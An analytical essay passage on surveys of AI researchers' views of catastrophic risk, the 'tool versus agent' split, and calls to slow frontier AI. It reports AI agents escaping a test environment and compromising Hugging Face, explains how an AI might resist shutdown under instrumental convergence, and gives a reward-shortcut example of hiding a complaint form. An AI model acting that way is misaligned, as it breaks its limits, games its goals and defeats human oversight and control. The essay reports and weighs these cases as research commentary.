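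The claim that researchers fear extinction is also questionable. Most ESPAI respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, and many doubted that AI systems would seek power, which is a central step in the argument for extinction. Grace and colleagues asked about 650 respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance".

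Respondents were also unsure whether AI would improve explosively after HLMI. They read an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct. When AI Impacts asked directly how likely technological progress was to become dramatically faster, the median estimate was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

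### "Exactly what you ask for, not what you want"

Much of the concern about superintelligence rests on the problem Stuart Russell describes. An AI system told to reduce a company's customer complaints could improve the product, or it could make the complaint form impossible to find. A more capable system can find more such shortcuts, and people may have more trouble noticing them or intervening.

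In the 2023 ESPAI, 54% of respondents thought the alignment problem was at least a very important problem, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Many saw no difference in value, so about 70% thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. Critics of long-term safety research could fairly cite the 31% as evidence that most researchers didn't consider the problem especially urgent, and supporters could fairly cite the 70%.

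Researchers may think a problem very important but not want to work on it first. It may seem too early to work on, since the systems that would make it dangerous don't exist yet. It may also seem too hard, as 57% of respondents thought it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. And most respondents already work on one of those other problems and presumably think it worthwhile, so they would have to rank this one above their own work. AI Impacts didn't ask which of these reasons applied. Respondents rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder in 2022 than in 2016, so opinion was already changing before ChatGPT came out.

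The 54% doesn't measure concern about superintelligence alone either. AI Impacts presented the problem as one of highly advanced AI, but today's software could also take shortcuts such as hiding a complaint form. Some respondents may have been thinking of systems they had already seen do this.

### Tools and agents

Severin Field, who later led the interviews about automated AI research, surveyed 111 AI experts to look for the beliefs behind the disagreement (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

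Field found that beliefs about AI tended to cluster into two views. In the "controllable tool" view, AI will remain a tool without goals of its own, people can always switch it off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and stay in control, so researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously.

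The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with six of Field's nine statements, followed by each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, paraphrased | Agreed | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
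| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |

The best-known result is that 77% of respondents (78% in the abstract) agreed that researchers "should be concerned". This is weak evidence of a consensus, because agreeing with that statement commits a person to very little. The shares for the first and third statements add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that the risks are exaggerated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

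The two views are tendencies that don't divide researchers into clear groups. Academics and industry researchers averaged close to the middle of the scale on most statements, so a typical respondent outside AI safety doesn't fit clearly into either view. The safety researchers differ from the other groups, but all of their averages are consistent with a group of seven people, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

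People who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were more likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated (a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match). Some of the disagreement about risk therefore probably comes from different expectations about when AGI will arrive.

### Does knowledge cause worry?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain concepts from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Money and computing power help with almost any task, and a system can hardly achieve anything if someone switches it off. A system could therefore resist being switched off even if nobody built it to value its own survival.

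Only 21% of respondents knew this concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. In the abstract, Field describes the 21% as the share who "had heard of" the concept, but the detailed results show that more had.

Respondents who knew such concepts were less likely to hold the "tool" view. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AI would lack its own goals, compared with 41% of the others. The gap was wider for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than humans). Of those who knew that concept, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

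Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This is plausible, because someone who has never come across a reason why an AI might resist being switched off will naturally assume that people could switch it off.

It is just as plausible that worried people read more about what worries them. Safety researchers are the clearest example. Concern probably led many of them to the job, where they learned its vocabulary. Even a small number of them in a sample of 111 could produce much of the link between familiarity and worry.

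Field's survey included an experiment that might have helped separate the two explanations. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a Wired article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the alarming texts had much the same effect as the Wired article. This counts against the idea that a brief explanation changes experts' minds. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of years of study, though, and only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. Many newcomers at the Harvard book talk did raise their estimates, but they had chosen to attend and had heard a whole talk by a committed advocate.

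The link is also weaker than Field's conclusion implies. The strongest correlation between knowing a concept and any of the key beliefs was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. Knowing the concepts hardly predicted whether people thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Knowing a term is a poor measure of understanding the argument behind it. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, though far fewer knew the name of the theory that predicts this. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in ESPAI, knew the arguments about existential risk and objected to them. The most worried respondents in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning than the others. Still, the evidence that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works is no better than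 the evidence that scepticism comes from ignorance. Researchers could learn more by following the same people for several years and recording whether they read about AI risk before or after they became worried.

### How the distant risk came closer

Researchers have seen some chance of superintelligence in the near term. In October 2023, the combined ESPAI forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Field's respondents were more divided, with 42% saying AGI was too far away to worry about and only 27% saying existing machine learning methods could produce it.

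Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. After AI's mathematical proofs of late 2026, it is much harder to say that such AI is too far away to think about. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a similar change for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. The idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but Conitzer now considers it plausible because of what current AI can do in programming, mathematics and research. He also argues that there are no clear frameworks for thinking about where it would lead.

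AI company employees have begun to treat superintelligence as a practical matter. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writes that researchers at the top companies worry more about automating their own job than any other job. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI could outpace our ability to understand or control it. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the number of signatures later passed 1,200.

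The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stresses that they did not ask anyone to pause now. Someone who wants AI to advance quickly could sign in good conscience, so that a slowdown is possible if needed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

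Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In November, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that he had told an audience in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

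Three years is shorter than the Delphi study's five-year period, so this is a near-term risk by the usual definition. Sorting worries into "near-term" and "superintelligence" no longer makes much sense, because the risks from superintelligence don't always come later.

Like the employees' statement, Christiano's warning isn't survey data. He didn't attach a number to "high risk", and nobody knows how many of his peers would agree. The best comparison from the same year is the LEAP panel, whose median expert in May and June 2026 gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, even if progress was rapid. That is much less alarming than Christiano's warning, though the two don't strictly contradict each other, because an AI takeover might not kill that many people.

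### Do researchers now want to slow down?

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers. More than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems.

According to Tech Brew, about four in ten respondents to the earlier London survey thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should.

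| Survey | Subject of the question | Share favouring restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | The rate of AI progress over five years that would make them most optimistic | 35% (30% "somewhat slower", 5% "much slower") |
| London survey, mid-2024 | Whether to develop AI as quickly as possible | About 40% said no |
| Field, published in January 2025 | When to build AGI | 49% (42% "eventually, but not soon", 7% "never") |
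| Sandle, reported in November 2026 | Slowing or stopping frontier AI development | More than half |

The shares rise steadily down the table, but this doesn't establish a trend because the questions differed. Close to half of Field's respondents already favoured delay when asked about AGI in particular, and many people who would delay AGI are happy to see other AI improve. Frontier development also happens mostly at a few large companies, so academics can favour slowing it without giving up any of their own work.

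"Slowing or stopping" combines people who want a little more time for testing with people who want a ban. In 2023, Grace and colleagues separated the degrees of slowing, and six times as many respondents chose "somewhat slower" as "much slower". Respondents might also want to slow AI down because of job losses, cyberattacks or deepfakes, so majority support for slowing down doesn't necessarily mean that most respondents are worried about superintelligence.

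Sandle's article suggests that unease about the pace of AI now extends beyond a small group of safety campaigners, but it already did in 2023, when about a third of ESPAI respondents preferred slower progress. The new result is consistent with a real increase in concern since then, which would not be surprising after the past year, but the surveys asked questions too different to show how large the increase was.

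### What sceptics can still say

Some objections to slowing down are political, so a government could accept everything the employees wrote about the risk and still refuse to act. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration sees slowing down as a threat of its own because it believes China wouldn't pause. China has called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

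The technical objections are more relevant to the surveys. One of Field's respondents complained that people who expect AGI soon "extrapolate naively from a graph". AI progress has mostly been faster than experts expected, which weakens that criticism as a forecast. But an AI system's ability to solve hard problems doesn't show that it wants anything. Someone can believe that AI will soon outperform every mathematician and still remain a tool, and the recent mathematical results don't refute this.

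The behaviour of AI agents provides better evidence on that point. Axios reports that OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. This makes it harder to insist that people can always keep AI within the limits they set. A sceptic can reasonably reply that an agent can break out of a test environment while pursuing the task it was given, and that a contained incident is very different from a takeover. It would be well worth asking the same respondents about Field's off-switch statement again.

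Company employees also have their own interests. They know unreleased systems better than outsiders do, but they may overrate the importance of their work, and their employers benefit if investors believe that AI is about to become immensely powerful. Still, company leaders did fairly well when Benjamin Todd scored recent forecasts. That is a reason to take their predicted dates seriously, though it doesn't show whether they are right about the danger.

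### Whether the two concerns compete

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons, while technology executives grow very rich. Some of Field's respondents had similar worries. When asked about the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one said the most pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI.

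This claim rests partly on attention being limited. A parliament that spends a year on rules for self-improving AI may never get to biased hiring software, and a newspaper that puts one risk on its front page has less room there for others. If company executives can choose which danger the public discusses, they have a reason to prefer one that makes their products sound powerful over one that makes them liable for damages.

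Near-term risks and superintelligence look like competing worries in the London survey mainly because each respondent had to name one main worry. Researchers may still be concerned about both. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety research often slows important progress and wastes time.

In many cases, the same measures would help with both near-term risks and risks from superintelligence. Several signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* cited existing dangers as reasons for their support. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, mentioned tests showing that AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software, which could enable large-scale cyberattacks. Micah Carroll of OpenAI worried about both misuse and AI systems with the wrong aims. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel thought faster progress was riskier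 because it leaves less time to adapt. More time to adapt would also help with fraud and unemployment.

Other measures help with only one kind of risk. Tools for pacing automated AI research would do nothing for someone whom a biased program turned down for a job, just as labelling deepfakes wouldn't help control a self-improving system. These measures do compete for money and political effort, and someone has to decide how to divide both.

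The surveys offer little guidance on whether to fund work on near-term risks or superintelligence first. ESPAI's question about safety research covered both kinds of risk, so the answers don't show which one respondents would put first. A survey team could ask researchers to divide a fixed sum among several goals, such as preventing AI-enabled fraud, protecting against engineered viruses and keeping superintelligent systems under control. Respondents would then have to give less to one goal to give more to another, which they don't have to do when they rate their concern about each danger.
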